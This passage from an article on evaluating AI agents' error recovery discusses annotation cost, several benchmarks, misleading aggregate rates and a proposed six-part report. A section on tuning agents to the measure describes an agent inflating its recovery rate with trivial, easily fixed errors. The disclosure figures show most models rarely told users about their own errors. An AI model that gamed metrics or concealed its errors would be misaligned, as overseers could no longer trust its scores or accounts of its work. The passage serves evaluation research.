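Annotation is a more serious obstacle. For ReInBench, three researchers each checked every label. Duan and colleagues don't say how long this took, but if each researcher spent ten minutes per run, the 1,259 runs would have taken them about 630 hours combined. By contrast, Khanal and colleagues estimate that running all 23,392 of their attempts cost $80 to $120.

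Evaluators don't need to annotate everything, though. About 100 errors are enough to estimate a recovery rate near 60% to within about ten percentage points either way, though the margin is slightly wider if several errors come from the same run. At one error per run and ten minutes per check, three reviewers who each check every error would need about 50 hours in total. Estimating separate rates for each type of error requires more annotation. If only one error in five is a mistake, finding 100 mistakes means annotating about 500 errors.

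Software can do some of the checking without anyone reading a trace. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, then checked the simulated system's records. In the main test, the system carried out a request, such as renewing a paid subscription, but the confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the tasks they completed normally, they completed only 46.7% with the fault. Comparing the two runs shows whether a model failed to recover or couldn't do the task in the first place.

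But a lost confirmation is a tool fault, not the agent's own error. The results also depend on the surrounding software. On the subscription task, agents that simply retried recovered 40% of the time, but they recovered every time when the payment service recognised and ignored repeated requests.

*SecondChance* comes closer to testing how an agent handles its own errors, and it takes moderate effort. Researchers have to identify and check each saved error only once, and can then test every new model on the same set. Software checks whether the error is gone, but an AI judge still has to assess what the agent told the user.

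### When a falling rate hides an improvement

A recovery rate can fall even though nothing has got worse. Suppose a new model makes fewer slips than an old one but just as many mistakes, and both fix 90% of their slips and 30% of their mistakes. The new model's overall recovery rate is lower because mistakes make up a larger share of its errors.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips fixed | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
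| Mistakes fixed | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Overall recovery rate | 78% | 60% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 22 | 16 |

The new model is better, since it leaves fewer errors uncorrected and is no worse at fixing either type. Its recovery rate is lower only because it no longer makes most of the errors that were easy to fix.

Something similar may have happened in GraceBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 11 models, at 64%, but returned from only 56–58% of its detours, the lowest share. UI-TARS-1.5-7B returned from about 79% of its detours but completed only 10–15% of the tasks, partly because about half of its steps were detours. GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at recovering, or it may make only the detours that are hard to recover from. A capable model that found a valid route missing from the map would also count as failing to return. We can't tell from the overall rates which explanation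 is right.

Reporting recovery by error type solves much of this problem. To compare models with a single number, evaluators can apply each model's recovery rates to the same mix of errors, as epidemiologists do when comparing death rates between populations of different ages. With the old model's mix, the new model in the table would also score 78%. This works only if annotators can sort errors into types consistently. Even then, errors of the same type can vary in difficulty.

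Giving every model the same errors avoids the need for sorting and lets researchers check in advance which errors can be fixed. *SecondChance* demonstrates a fix for 57 of its 129 errors, shows that 15 can't be fixed, and doesn't determine whether the other 57 can be. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of the errors it faced when it had no help and 27% when it had a repair plan. On errors with a known fix, the best model's rate with a plan was 54%, excluding the personal-app tasks, which only the open models attempted. Low recovery rates can therefore be partly due to errors that no agent could have fixed.

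Environments also differ in how often recovery is possible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested whether a known correct solution would still work if applied partway through an agent's run. The recoverable share ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% in telecom customer service, although the coding result depended heavily on how the researchers defined the repair. Raw recovery rates from two such environments would be a poor basis for comparing agents.

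Testing models on shared errors has its own drawback, because most of them have to take over another agent's work. The errors in a fixed collection may also stop resembling those that newer models make. Evaluators still need each agent's own runs to find out how often it errs and how it handles its own errors.

### Tuning agents to the measure

Training an agent to raise its recovery rate might lead it to make more errors that are easy to fix. Suppose an agent makes five errors and fixes three, for a rate of 60%. If it also made 95 typing errors and corrected them all, its rate would rise to 98%, but two errors would still be unfixed. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that developers could optimise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

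Reporting errors per step alongside recovery would expose this trick. A test on saved errors would also be harder to game, because the agent doesn't choose which errors it faces. Some tuning of this kind would be welcome, though. Saving a draft before sending an email makes an agent's errors easier to repair, which is an improvement as long as the agent doesn't leave more of them uncorrected.

### A minimal report

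A useful report needs six quantities. The example is invented and covers 200 runs averaging 50 steps each.

| Quantity | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | All errors, including those the agent later fixed | 200 in 10,000 steps (2%) |
| Detection | Errors the agent noticed, with a separate count of those it noticed only after an error message | 120 of 200 (60%), 45 of them after a message |
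| False alarms | Correct steps where the agent reported a problem | 98 of 9,800 (1%) |
| Recovery by error type | Errors whose effects are gone by the end of the run | 108 of 120 slips (90%), 24 of 80 mistakes (30%) |
| Delay | Errors fixed within five steps | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Harm before recovery | Errors that affected other people or systems before the agent fixed them, and how many had lasting effects | 12, of which 5 had lasting effects |

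Errors should be reported relative to the amount of work done, because some agents do more than others. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with driverless cars tested on public roads in California. The manufacturers rank differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number per mile.

GraceBench averages delay over successful recoveries only, so an agent that recovers from easy errors but never from hard ones looks fast. Measuring the share of all errors fixed within five steps avoids this problem.

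Evaluations should report harm separately because an agent can finish a task after doing damage, or do more damage while trying to recover. In *UndoBench*, the simplest retry method caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials. In *SecondChance*, models with a repair plan corrected 25 of their own errors in the personal-app tasks but damaged something else in four of those cases.

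If users rely on the agent's account of its work, the report should also give the share of errors the agent disclosed. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%.

The six quantities also allow a rough check against the success rate. The agent in the example left 68 errors uncorrected, or 0.68 per 100 steps, so it should finish about 71% of its 50-step tasks according to the compounding formula. If it finishes 90%, many of the remaining errors are probably harmless or concentrated in a few tasks. If it finishes only 50%, the annotators may have missed errors, or the agent may be failing for other reasons, such as running out of steps.

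### When the extra work is worthwhile

A success rate is usually enough for short tasks whose results someone will check. It is also enough for choosing between two agents when the test closely matches the work and checks for unwanted side effects. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters more when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but could be unacceptable working alone.

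The full report is most useful for agents that will work unattended for a long time, take actions that are hard to reverse, or get less feedback than they did in testing. It also helps developers decide whether to work on preventing, noticing or repairing errors.

Anyone unsure whether to produce the full report could start by reading 50 randomly chosen successful runs and looking for errors the agent left behind, which the success rate does not measure. If careful readers find none, the true share of successful runs with such an error is probably below about 6%. If they find several, some runs counted as successes contain damage, and the full report is probably worth the effort.
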